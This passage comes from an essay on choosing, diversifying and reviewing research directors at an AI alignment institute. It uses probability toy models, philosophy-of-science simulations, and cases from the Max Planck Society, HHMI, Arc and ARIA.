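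SFF also has separate tracks for work on freedom and fairness, each with its own recommenders and budget. An institute could similarly reserve a place on its shortlist for a neglected agenda and have different people choose who fills it. But the S-process is attractive mainly because money can be divided, so two recommenders who disagree can both get part of what they want. MATS has a similar advantage because it takes on dozens of mentors for its training programme for a few months at a time. It can accept two people who consider each other's work hopeless and invite only one of them back. A committee that appoints one director for seven years can't accommodate both sides in either of these ways.

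### Who should sit on the committee

All four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2016 came from machine learning or had moved into it, and none belonged to MIRI, whose agenda they were judging. They could recognise good mathematics, but their view of its relevance depended on how they expected people to build advanced AI. An adviser who shared MIRI's expectations might have lost the argument in the day-long meeting, but the others would at least have had to answer someone who held those expectations.

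An alignment committee should include voting members from at least two research agendas who disagree about something important, such as whether experiments on today's models reveal much about far stronger ones. The founder should choose these members before knowing who the candidates are, because otherwise each side will lobby for members who favour its preferred candidate.

The committee can include people from neighbouring sciences who understand part of the work and have less to gain from the result. A mathematician can tell whether a theorem is deep or merely complicated, and a computer-security researcher has seen defences that worked until someone seriously tried to break them. The committee also needs someone who has run a research institute, because few alignment researchers have seen a director fail. These outsiders are as useful here as in the Max Planck Society's sections, but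 they shouldn't be the majority, because they would then tend to choose the candidate whose record was most familiar to them.

Similar people tend to agree. In the Norwegian data, even reviewers of the same gender disagreed a little less. If the whole committee agrees quickly, the chair should check whether its members formed their opinions separately.

Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would exclude too many referees, because in a field as small as alignment, most people qualified to judge a candidate will have worked with her, competed with her for money or argued with her online. Li's study of NIH panels suggests that removing everyone with a close intellectual connection would make decisions worse. Open Philanthropy took a milder approach in 2016 when it asked MIRI for papers by newer staff, partly because some older work might have included collaborations with Christiano, who was going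 to be one of the reviewers.

A committee could separate giving evidence from voting, for instance like this:

| Member's tie to a candidate | Can give written evidence? | Can vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, relative or close friend | No | No |
| Former supervisor or student, or recent co-author | Yes | No |
| Employee of a company that would profit from the candidate's agenda | Yes | No |
| Works on the same agenda or a rival one, with no personal tie | Yes | Yes |

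A candidate's rivals need to disclose their interests as much as her friends do. A researcher whose own group would lose staff or donations to the new institute has a reason to give its likely director a low score. A committee member who can't vote on one finalist should not vote on the others either, because marking them down would help that finalist just as much.

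## Should directors be chosen one at a time or as a set?

An institute with two director posts can choose the best candidate for each post separately or look for the best pair. The results can differ even if the committee judges every candidate perfectly, because two directors who share a research agenda will both fail if that agenda is mistaken.

Separate votes can also give the largest camp more than its share. If 70% of possible referees back agenda A and random panels of five fill two posts by majority vote, A gets both posts 70% of the time when each post has its own panel, and 84% of the time when one panel fills both.

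### Two posts and two agendas

Suppose agenda A has a 50% chance of being sound and agenda B a 30% chance, independently. A director working on a sound agenda succeeds with probability *q*, whatever her colleagues do, and nobody succeeds on an unsound one. If the institute needs at least one success, its chances are:

- with two A directors, 0.5 × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] = *q* − 0.5*q*²
- with one of each, 1 − (1 − 0.5*q*)(1 − 0.3*q*) = 0.8*q* − 0.15*q*²

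If *q* is 0.7, two A directors have a 45.5% chance of success, and one A and one B director have a 48.7% chance. A committee that ranked people individually would choose the worse pair, because each A candidate has a 35% chance of success on her own and the B candidate has only 21%. If *q* is 0.4, two A directors are the better pair, at 32% against 29.6%. The two pairs are equally good when 0.2*q* = 0.35*q*², which gives *q* = 4/7, or about 0.57.

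A second director working on agenda A makes a difference only if A is sound and the first director fails. If directors usually succeed on a sound agenda, the second is mostly redundant, and the committee should instead choose someone with a different agenda in case A is wrong. If directors usually fail even on a sound agenda, a second attempt at A, which is more likely to be sound, is worth more than a first attempt at another agenda. A committee therefore has more reason to mix agendas when it is very confident in its candidates.

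In alignment, *q* may well be far below 4/7, which would favour two A directors. But the crossing point is very sensitive to the other numbers. If A is sound with probability *a* and B with a lower probability *b*, one of each is better when

*q* > (*a* − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*)].

Raising B's chance from 30% to 45% lowers the crossing point from 0.57 to 0.18, and few committees could tell an agenda with a 30% chance from one with a 45% chance.

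It also matters whether the agendas would fail for the same reason. This table keeps the original 50% and 30%:

| Relation between A and B | Chance with one of each | One of each is better when |
|---|---|---|
| At most one is sound | 0.8*q* | *q* is above 0.4 |
| Independent | 0.8*q* − 0.15*q*² | *q* is above 0.57 |
| B is sound only if A is | 0.8*q* − 0.3*q*² | Never |

Interpretability and AI control use different methods, but both could fail if findings from current models don't carry over to much stronger ones. A committee that appointed a director from each to spread its risk might therefore reduce that risk less than it expected.

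Disagreement among the referees strengthens the case for mixing. Suppose half of them give A 50% and B 30%, and the other half reverse the numbers. If *q* is 0.7, both camps think one director from each agenda is the best pair, so they can agree on whom to appoint without agreeing on which agenda is better. If *q* is 0.4, each camp slightly prefers two directors from its own agenda, rating that pair at 32%, but rates two from the other agenda at only 19.2%. Both camps rate the mixed pair at 29.6%, while either matching pair averages 25.6% across the two camps.

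The committee can also work out how much individual quality to give up for variety. If the A candidates each have a *q* of 0.7, a B candidate is a better second choice than another A as long as her *q* is above 0.54.

All of this assumes that a second success adds nothing. If two successes were worth twice as much as one, two A directors would always be better on average.

### Kitcher's chemists

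The philosopher Philip Kitcher raised the same problem for whole fields in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), asking whether scientists who each choose sensibly could still form a badly run community. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists appeared to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for this, even if du Toit's choice was irrational.

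In Kitcher's simplest model, *N* chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. With unlimited people, the methods would succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. With *n* people, a method's chance is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *k* measures how quickly extra people help. The early recruits to a method therefore add more than the later ones. Kitcher assumes that the methods can't both succeed, which makes the total chance a simple sum. It is highest when the number using the better method is

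*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*).

With ten chemists, *k* = 0.3 and prospects of 0.5 and 0.3, the formula gives 5.85 chemists on the better method. If six work on that method and four on the other, they have a 63% chance of finding the structure. If all ten choose the better method, as each might reasonably do when deciding alone, the chance is 48%.

Kitcher then showed that ambition could lead some chemists to choose the less promising method. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. A crowded method becomes less attractive, so some chemists switch. In the ten-chemist example, seven would settle on the better method and three on the other, which gives the group a 62% chance of finding the structure.

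In 2003 Michael Strevens extended this idea in a study of the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Like Kitcher, he found that self-interested scientists could divide themselves well among research projects under certain assumptions.

Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when somebody finds it. In alignment, a theorist who solved an important problem might get little credit from people who thought the problem irrelevant, so the hope of credit would not draw many researchers to a neglected agenda. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that the distribution of effort also depends on institutions inside and outside science. A founder with several posts to fill is one of those institutions, and can place people directly. Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who did this for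 all of science, but his monarch knew the true merits of every theory.

### Mavericks on a map

Directors can also differ in how they look for ideas. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists moving around a map where each square represented a way of investigating a topic. The height of a square represented the importance of what scientists would learn there. The map was 101 squares on each side and had two hills.

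Some simulated scientists, the controls, ignored everyone else and tried to climb. Followers preferred squares that others had visited, and mavericks avoided those squares. Groups of ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, but took a median of 2,553 rounds. No group of ten followers found both, and even groups of 200 did so only 12% of the time. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that mavericks did far better than controls or followers, and that adding some mavericks made followers more productive.

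In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found programming errors in two of the three strategies. According to the published description, controls should have walked across flat ground in a straight line, turning occasionally, but in the program they stood still 98% of the time.

Alexander and his co-authors then tried scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill. Groups of ten found both peaks in 99% of runs, with a median time of 141 steps. Unlike the controls, these wanderers could see which way was uphill, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Alexander and his co-authors concluded that the apparent benefits of variety came largely from the errors. They argued that on more complicated maps, whether dividing the work helps can depend on features nobody could know beforehand.

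Later work is more mixed. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the scientists' rules affected them. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, pointed out that the original model implies everyone should be a maverick, and attributed this to implausible modelling choices. In her own version, a mixture of explorers and followers did help, with one restriction.

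It is still plausible that a field needs both explorers and people who follow up their discoveries, but these simulations give a committee little reason to reserve a post for a maverick. Weisberg and Muldoon also assumed that scientists working on the same topic would judge importance in nearly the same way, whereas alignment researchers would disagree about which approaches are important.

### Keeping a theory alive

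A field can also abandon a good idea too early. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients seemed to show that bacteria could not live in the human stomach, and most researchers stopped investigating whether bacteria caused ulcers. Decades later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established that bacteria cause most ulcers, and they shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this danger in 2007 and 2010. In a typical version, scientists know that one treatment works half the time, and suspect that another is slightly better or slightly worse. Each round proceeds as follows:

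1. Every scientist uses the treatment she currently thinks better, many times over.
2. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
3. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If an unlucky run of results turns everyone against the new treatment, they stop using it and never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were right more often, because unlucky results in one place did not immediately convince everyone.

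In Zollman's model, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the numbers and found that the benefit of fewer connections often disappeared. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the benefit was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards. In groups of 100 with Zollman's original success rates, scientists who shared everything reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Those who shared only with two neighbours always reached it, but needed 1,977 rounds.

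The benefit therefore appears mainly when the group is small, the data are scarce and the theories are hard to tell apart. Alignment seems to fit that description, but Rosenstock and colleagues warn that these models match real communities only loosely. Their more robust finding is that, in every model they discussed, a group did better if it kept exploring different theories for a while before settling on one. They suggest better ways to achieve this than restricting communication, such as having more stubborn or exploratory scientists, or requiring more data before anyone drops a theory.

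A director with a secure budget can be one of those stubborn scientists and still share all her results. This is a good argument for appointing someone from an agenda that nearly everyone else has left, because otherwise researchers may never find out whether leaving was right. The argument is weaker for an agenda that several other well-funded groups are pursuing, because their work would continue without the institute.

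### What variety costs

Splitting an institute can leave every department too small. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method makes slow progress until enough people work on it. Suppose agenda A has a 50% chance of success with 20 people, the other agenda has a 30% chance with 20 people, and the institute can afford only 20 people in total. If all 20 worked on A, the chance of success would be 50%. Two departments of ten would have chances of 25% and 15%, or 40% in total. With 40 people, the institute could fully staff both.

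A neglected agenda is also hard to start if it needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person who switches to it achieves almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy was "local autocracy", in which laboratory directors who switch take their whole group with them. A research director can do this if her department is big enough. The number of people needed differs between agendas. A few theorists could work on agent foundations with little more than whiteboards, while an experimental group also needs engineers and computing power. Departments of equal size could therefore waste money on one agenda and underfund the other.

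Directors from different agendas may also be unable to judge each other's work. Suppose a theorist says her department has had an excellent year. Her colleague in interpretability can check that she has published proofs, but not whether they matter, and she can't tell whether his circuits matter either. They will probably leave each other alone, and when one wants to hire a weak candidate, the other may agree in return for the same favour later. Two interpretability directors could criticise each other's experiments much more usefully, but perhaps neither would question whether interpretability would work at all.

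The institute can reduce this problem by bringing in outside specialists for each department and asking the directors to discuss the assumptions behind their agendas. It could also look for directors who understand more than one agenda. A theorist who has run experiments might add slightly less variety than one who has only done theory, but she would be a better colleague and a more useful critic.

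Another problem with quotas is that if an institute always reserves a post for agent foundations, its theorists no longer have to show that the agenda deserves one. Suppose B's chance of being sound falls from 30% to 5% while A's stays at 50%. Choosing one director from each is then better only if *q* is above 0.95, but a quota would still reserve a post for B. Candidates would also describe their work in whatever terms qualified them for that post. Reserving a place on the shortlist is safer, because the committee can seriously consider a neglected agenda and still reject it.

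### One director or several

An institute with one director avoids most of these problems. She can build a department of a useful size, hire people who understand each other, and move quickly. But if her agenda is unsound, most of the institute's work may be wasted. She could hedge by giving small independent groups to researchers who disagree with her, although she would then be choosing and funding her own critics.

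An institute with several directors can pursue a mix of research agendas, but it won't necessarily do so. If the first two directors share an agenda and help choose the third, they may argue against a founder's plan to use that appointment to add variety.

A founder can appoint directors at different times, since strong candidates become available at different times and the founder may learn something from the first appointment. Before appointing anyone, the founder could write down which assumption the first two directors must not share. For example, if the first director's work depends on experiments with present models carrying over to stronger ones, the second director's work should not depend on that. The first director would know about this condition when she accepted the job. She could advise on who was the best candidate for the second post, but couldn't use it to extend her own department.

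A founder with only one post to fill can still add variety to the field. If ten founders each appoint the best available person from agenda A, each decision may be sensible, but all ten institutes will pursue the same idea. Kitcher's chemists make the same mistake when all ten choose the better method.

### When nobody agrees on the list

A committee that wants to appoint a varied set must first decide what counts as a different agenda. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of 105 research areas in their survey, while many researchers would name only a handful of agendas. If the committee promises one post to each agenda, a well-organised camp can gain posts by splitting its work into circuits, sparse autoencoders and model organisms. A critic of all three might consider them a single bet on experiments with present models.

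The committee would do better to sort candidates by what has to be true for their work to help:

1. Each finalist writes down the few assumptions that her agenda depends on, and a critic adds any she has missed.
2. The committee groups finalists whose agendas would fail together, whatever the agendas are called.
3. Referees estimate how likely each assumption is to hold, and how likely each finalist is to succeed if it does.
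4. The committee compares pairs of finalists rather than individuals. Six finalists make 15 pairs, few enough to discuss one by one.
5. It repeats the comparison using each referee's own estimates, and looks for a pair that does reasonably well on most of them.

The numbers will be rough, so the committee should not choose one pair over another because it scores one percentage point higher. Working through them is still useful because it shows whether two referees disagree about a candidate's ability or about an assumption that affects half the shortlist. The committee should also accept applications from people whose account of the problem fits none of the groups, since any list of groups drawn up in advance reflects what its authors already consider possible.

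### Counting what others already fund

An institute's directors are only part of the field, so the committee should count the work that companies, universities and government institutes already support. In the two-director example with *q* at 0.4, two A directors were better than one of each. But if one equally capable outside team already works on A, adding two A directors would raise the field's chance of at least one success to 39.2%, while adding one of each would raise it to 40.2%.

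The effect grows quickly with the number of outside teams. With five outside teams on A and none on B, one more A director would add 1.6 percentage points and a B director 6.5, even though A is still more likely to work. A committee that ignored the outside teams would choose the A director and gain 4.9 points less.

Surveys are a poor guide to how alignment researchers are divided among agendas. About twice as many respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey gave a rating to research on detecting latent capabilities as to interpretability foundations, but this reflects who answered and what they felt able to judge. Interpretability has been so fashionable that treating these numbers as a headcount of the field would be badly misleading. Counting papers would miss much of the work inside companies, and counting grants would miss what companies spend on salaries and computing.

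A committee could get better figures by asking the main employers how many people work on each agenda, counting part-time researchers as fractions and recording the date. It should group these people by the assumptions behind their work, just as it groups the finalists, because researchers who depend on the same assumption are likely to fail together if it is wrong.

Outside work should sometimes count only in part. A company may keep its best results secret, so they might make only its own models safer. It may also study only the failures that affect its products, or change direction at short notice, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders. The committee should therefore ask how likely each outside team is to continue its work and publish it, and give more weight to a university group with five years of funding than to a company team that may be reassigned next year.

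## How long should the appointment last, and how can a mistake be corrected?

A committee can do all this well and still appoint the wrong person, or a good person whose agenda stops making sense three years later. The damage depends on how soon the institute notices the problem and what it can do to correct it.

### Renewal at the three institutions

Max Planck directors and HHMI investigators normally serve seven years at a time, and Arc's Core Investigators serve eight. All three institutions can renew the appointment. Under the Max Planck Society's *Rules of Procedure for the Assignment of Directorship* (1974), renewal works like this:

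1. At least a year before the term ends, the vice-president responsible for the director's section reports to the Society's Executive Committee.
2. If nothing calls for closer investigation, the Executive Committee renews the directorship for another seven years. It has to decide at least six months before the term runs out.
3. If it wants an investigation, it asks five scientists for a recommendation within three months. They are a chair, two members of the director's section and one from each of the other two sections, and none of them may work at her institute.
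4. The five hear the director and can consult outside experts. If they favour renewal, the Executive Committee should agree. If they oppose it, the Executive Committee must hear the director itself before it decides.
5. A director who loses her post has four weeks to appeal to the Senate, whose decision is final.

The Senate revised its rules on directorships in 2023 and may have changed some of these details.

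Renewal is therefore the default, and nobody has to justify it. But when a director retires, her institute has to justify continuing the same research. *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG* reports that the reformers who introduced the seven-year limit in 1972 had hoped to use it to plan research, but the directors got them to weaken it until it was useless for planning. The check has usually been a formality, although directors can't be certain to pass when money is short. Directors stay for about 20 years on average, or nearly three terms.

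The limit applies only to running an institute or department. A director remains a Scientific Member of the Society until she retires, and under the 1974 rules a former director is promised a position and the resources she needs for her work. The Executive Committee agrees the amount with her and the institute. This makes ending a directorship less cruel, but the Society keeps paying for some research that it no longer thinks deserves a department. Losing a directorship would also be harder on experimenters than on theorists, who need much less to continue their research.

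HHMI will renew an investigator's term as many times as she passes a review. She keeps her academic appointment, so she still has a university post if HHMI doesn't renew her term. According to Arc Institute (2025), Arc's Core Investigators can also hold faculty positions at a partner university, but they don't have to.

None of the three institutions says in these rules and descriptions how often it refuses to renew an appointment. Arc probably has no such figure yet, because its first eight-year terms cannot end before late 2029. Without these figures, a founder can't tell whether the reviews put anyone's job at risk. If an institute always renews its seven-year terms, the jobs are effectively permanent.

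### What the advisory boards examine

A Max Planck director gets more regular scrutiny from her institute's scientific advisory board. The board has five to 15 members, normally all from outside the Max Planck Society. Under the Society's *Rules for Scientific Advisory Boards and Guidelines for Evaluation* (2023), it usually visits every three years, and it first assesses a new department about three years after research begins. Members read a report by the institute, hear the directors present their results and plans, and talk to doctoral students and postdocs. They assess leadership as well as science, including whether young researchers are properly supervised.

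Every second visit is an extended evaluation, which covers six years and focuses more on judging performance than on giving advice. At least two outside scientists attend all the extended evaluations in a research field, so that they can compare how the boards conducted them. A board can't tell a director what to research, but if its verdict is clearly negative, the Executive Committee can cut the department's budget, normally by no more than 25%.

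These visits follow a schedule set for the whole research field rather than the director's contract. Because the cycle is six years and the director's term is seven, the most thorough review might come shortly before the renewal decision or several years earlier. An institute designing its own system could easily time the reviews to fit the renewal decisions.

Some of the rules would suit alignment well. Boards must allow for research with a higher risk of failure, and they must not give grades. If members disagree, the report must record the dissenting opinions, so a later reader can see when a lukewarm verdict came from opposing camps. The board should also include some scientists whose work is further from the institute's.

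The weakness is how the board's members are chosen. The institute nominates at least two people for every vacancy, though the president can choose someone else. Interpretability directors would probably nominate people who think interpretability is worth doing. The Society believes that only experts in the same or a similar field can competently judge basic research. In alignment, those experts could tell whether a director was carrying out her agenda well, but they would have little reason to ask whether the agenda itself was failing. The rules also list competition as a possible conflict of interest, so the president might exclude the rivals most likely to question the agenda.

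### The institute at Starnberg

In 1970 the Max Planck Society founded an institute at Starnberg, near Munich, around one man and a field that barely existed, and closed it 11 years later.

Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was a physicist and philosopher who had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project and later became a leading opponent of nuclear weapons. In 1967 he proposed an institute to study how science was changing the conditions of human life. Physicists had transformed world politics by making new weapons possible, and better medicine had caused rapid population growth. Weizsäcker thought researchers should investigate such side effects as carefully as scientists investigate nature.

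Leendertz (2015) describes in *Die Politik der Entpolitisierung* how the Senate approved the plan in 1968 despite misgivings about its politics and breadth. Executives from the chemical industry fought it hard. Weizsäcker's most important supporters were the Society's president, Adolf Butenandt, and Werner Heisenberg, who had taught Weizsäcker physics.

Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher and sociologist, became the second director in 1971. The Senate approved him by secret ballot, with 14 in favour, six against and three abstentions, whereas it approved every other appointment at that meeting unanimously in open votes. His section had warned that his political aims shaped his analysis from the start, and that he opposed purely empirical social science. The members therefore disagreed about what good social science was, as well as about Habermas.

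Leendertz finds that the institute's admirers saw it as the spearhead of critical scholarship and its opponents saw it as a training ground for the left, which made it difficult to assess its research without prejudice. Each decision about its staff or structure became political.

In 1975 the directors asked for a third department, in economics, partly to make the institute harder to close when Weizsäcker retired in 1980. Weizsäcker's own department already covered military strategy, developing economies, the study of science and the foundations of quantum theory. The institute's advisory board and a committee of the section feared that another department would fragment the institute, and the Society refused the request in 1976. The board's criticism had little to do with politics, but politics probably played a part in the refusal, since someone on the Executive Committee later recalled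 that the proposed candidate had been much too far to the left.

Weizsäcker was also impossible to replace, because nobody else worked on all his subjects, and only one of them, the study of science, fitted with Habermas's work. In 1979 the Senate decided to close Weizsäcker's department and appoint Ralf Dahrendorf, the director of the London School of Economics, alongside Habermas. Conservatives attacked the appointment, while people on the left suspected the Society of silencing awkward researchers. Dahrendorf turned the job down. Habermas then drew up another plan with two new candidates, one of whom also declined.

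Habermas resigned in April 1981. The University of Munich had refused him an honorary professorship for the second time, mainly for political reasons, and four of Weizsäcker's staff were suing over their dismissal. The only director left, the psychologist Franz Weinert, thought the institute was practically destroyed, and the Society closed it. The argument had also gone on for years in the newspapers. Leendertz (2014), in *Medialisierung der Wissenschaft*, describes the Society's slow and difficult efforts to handle the press more professionally.

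The research had some success, including *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas's main work of those years, which he wrote at Starnberg. But Leendertz shows that the experience made the Society much more cautious. The committee that planned the next social science institute wanted basic research with well-established theories and methods, and chose possible fields before it discussed any names. It decided against an institute for comparing cultures because that seemed too experimental. In 1984 the Senate unanimously appointed Renate Mayntz, an empirical sociologist who belonged to no political camp, and her institute opened in Cologne the following year. The Max Planck Society's *Jürgen Habermas* concedes that closing Starnberg never settled how a research organisation should examine the social consequences of science.

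The Society closed 20 departments and institutes between 1972 and 1984, often when a director retired, and moved about 550 posts to other work. It had also considered from the start closing Starnberg when Weizsäcker left. But by the time he left, any decision looked like a victory for one political side. It might have helped if the Society had agreed in 1970 on what would justify closure.

The founder of an alignment institute has similar reasons to settle this early and to define the director's field so that someone else could take it over. Otherwise one failure could discourage the founder from backing any unusual agenda, as Starnberg discouraged the Society from experiments in social science.

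### A fixed term at ARIA

Programme directors at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and use the agency's money to fund outside teams. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), the deadline makes directors bolder and forces them to cut projects that aren't working.

David Dalrymple, who sharply lowered his estimate of extinction risk in January 2026, ran ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme on these terms. His original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build support for releasing powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify its safety.

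Part of the money was for a team that would build specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. By November 2025 general-purpose models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Applications were about to close, and he thought he would probably reject them all. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls that it hadn't occurred to him to cancel the competition until the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and they cancelled it.

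ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into the mathematical tools. It then dropped a planned competition for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now spending £22 million on eight projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. By April 2026, Dalrymple, after almost three years, had handed over to Nora Ammann and become a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says another reason for the new direction was that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time.

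The fixed term seems to have had little to do with the change of course. Dalrymple made the first change while he was still in charge, which was possible because his superiors were willing to stop a competition at the last minute. The handover to Ammann also brought in less fresh judgement than it might seem, since ARIA says he had effectively been running the programme with Dalrymple.

Nearly all of this comes from ARIA's own publications. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so the new direction may still prove a mistake. Anyone who thought the gatekeeper was the programme's main contribution to AI safety could reasonably call the change a retreat. Changing direction was also easier for Dalrymple than it would be for a research director, who has a department of people hired for the old plan.

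### What an early review saves and costs

A founder both gains and loses by checking early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all appointments are mistakes, a director costs €5 million a year, and a mistaken director produces nothing of value. If the first real review comes after seven years, the expected loss by then is 0.5 × 7 × €5 million, or €17.5 million. If it comes after three years, the expected loss is €7.5 million, so the early review appears to save €10 million.

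But this assumes that the review is always right. A good director may have little to show after three years, when she has only just finished hiring, and even HHMI's investigators pulled ahead of similar scientists only in the fourth or fifth year. Suppose instead that the review dismisses a share *c* of the mistaken directors and a share *f* of the good ones. Let *L* be what the institute loses by dismissing a good director, in millions of euros, after counting the salary and research money it saves. Compared with waiting until the seventh year, the review gains the institute an average of

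10*c* − 0.5*fL*.

The table gives this gain for three reviews of different quality:

| Mistaken directors dismissed | Good directors dismissed | Gain if *L* is €40 million | Gain if *L* is €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | €7 million | €4 million |
| 70% | 30% | €1 million | −€8 million |
| 50% | 50% | −€5 million | −€20 million |

Founders appoint directors in the hope of a rare and very valuable success, so *L* is probably large. Assessors in alignment also disagree about what success would look like, so the review is likely to resemble the lower rows. A founder should therefore be reluctant to dismiss anyone after three years unless the failure is obvious. A director who expects to be judged that soon might also choose only projects she can finish in time.

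The founder can also reduce the expected loss before the first review to €3 million by starting the director on €2 million a year and providing the full €5 million only after three years. This would suit a theorist better than an experimenter. If the appointment proved to be a mistake, a 25% budget cut, as at Max Planck institutes, would save only €5 million over the remaining four years. But if the assessors were wrong about the director, she would still have most of her department, and the institute could restore the money at the next review.

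### Reviewing a director without a shared standard

The reviewers will disagree about what good alignment research is, just as the search committee did, but they can agree more easily on whether a director has done what she said she would, provided somebody wrote down her plans.

At appointment, the director and the institute could sign a short document that sets out:

- what she hopes to show after three years and after six
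- the signs of failure that she named before her interview
- what she assumes about AI progress and about other teams' work
- what will happen to her staff if the institute closes the department

A critic of her agenda should read the draft, because a director can easily choose signs of failure that will never appear. For a director in AI control, "monitors stop catching today's models" might be too easy a test, and a critic could ask for one with a model much stronger than its monitor. The item about staff is there because of cases like Starnberg, where Habermas felt unable to work with people suing to keep their jobs.

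The review panel could have two members who share the director's agenda, two who reject it and one from a neighbouring science. A rival who thought the agenda hopeless in 2027 will probably still think so in 2030, so the panel learns little by asking for her opinion again. It should ask how much each member's estimate of the agenda's prospects has changed, which requires the same people to record their estimates when the director is appointed.

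Suppose an ally first gives the agenda a 60% chance of success and a rival gives it 5%. Three years later the ally still says 60% and the rival says 15%. The average has risen only from 32.5% to 37.5%, but the rival has tripled her estimate, and the panel should find out which result persuaded her. It should pay equal attention if the ally's estimate has dropped to 40%. People don't like to admit they were wrong, so both should give their estimates privately.

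A director should also get credit for abandoning a plan for good reasons. Dalrymple would have failed a review based only on whether he funded the team he had promised to fund, but it would have been worse to spend £18 million on abilities he expected to arrive anyway. A panel could check whether the director acted soon after the evidence appeared and gave a reason that a critic could test. "General models now do this" can be tested, while "the field has moved on" may only mean that the work is no longer fashionable.

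However, if every change of direction earned credit, a director could avoid failure by setting a new goal whenever she was about to miss the old one. Whenever she changes direction, she should write a dated note stating her new aims and what would now count as failure, and the panel should read all the notes together. One change after a surprising result is a good sign, but three changes in six years, each shortly before a deadline, would need a very good explanation.

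None of this should delay action over mistreatment of staff. The institute can investigate a complaint in the director's second month without judging her research agenda.

### A seven-year term from 2027

A director who starts in January 2027 would finish her first seven years at the end of 2033. Forecasters disagree widely about what AI systems will be able to do by then.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a short timeline, with a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, early in the director's second year. This is weak evidence because it is a company's goal for its own product. In late July 2026, the estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032, in the director's sixth year, for the first general AI system.

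In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave a much later date for artificial general intelligence: 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The director would be in her fourth term by then. The forecast's definition requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so alignment research could change completely long before that. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

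The case for an early review is stronger if AI progress is expected to be fast, because a director's later years are then worth less. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that AI progress makes her department's work permanently irrelevant. Years four to seven would then be worth about 2.0 years of useful work on average, compared with about 3.5 if the chance were 3% a year. Dismissing a good director who starts slowly therefore loses less useful work when the chance is higher, while keeping the wrong director still costs €5 million a year.

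But finding a new director also takes time, and the Max Planck Society starts looking about three years before a director retires. If the short forecasts are right, an institute that dismissed its director in 2030 might not have a replacement in place until after the most important decisions had been made. The institute would usually do better to keep a capable director and change her plan.

Plans can go out of date quickly even if general AI is decades away. Dalrymple dropped a large part of his programme less than two years after publishing its plan, and a director appointed in 2027 could be in the same position by 2029.

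A founder who doesn't know which forecast to believe could offer a director the full seven years but review the department's plan more often than the director. The Max Planck Society already allows a two-year review cycle for institutes in transition, and its president can order an extra evaluation at any time. An alignment institute could name the events that would trigger an extra evaluation, such as AI agents reproducing a year of the department's experiments in a week, or another team refuting an assumption in the director's original document. The director would then have to explain what her department should do next, and her job would be in question only if she had no good answer.
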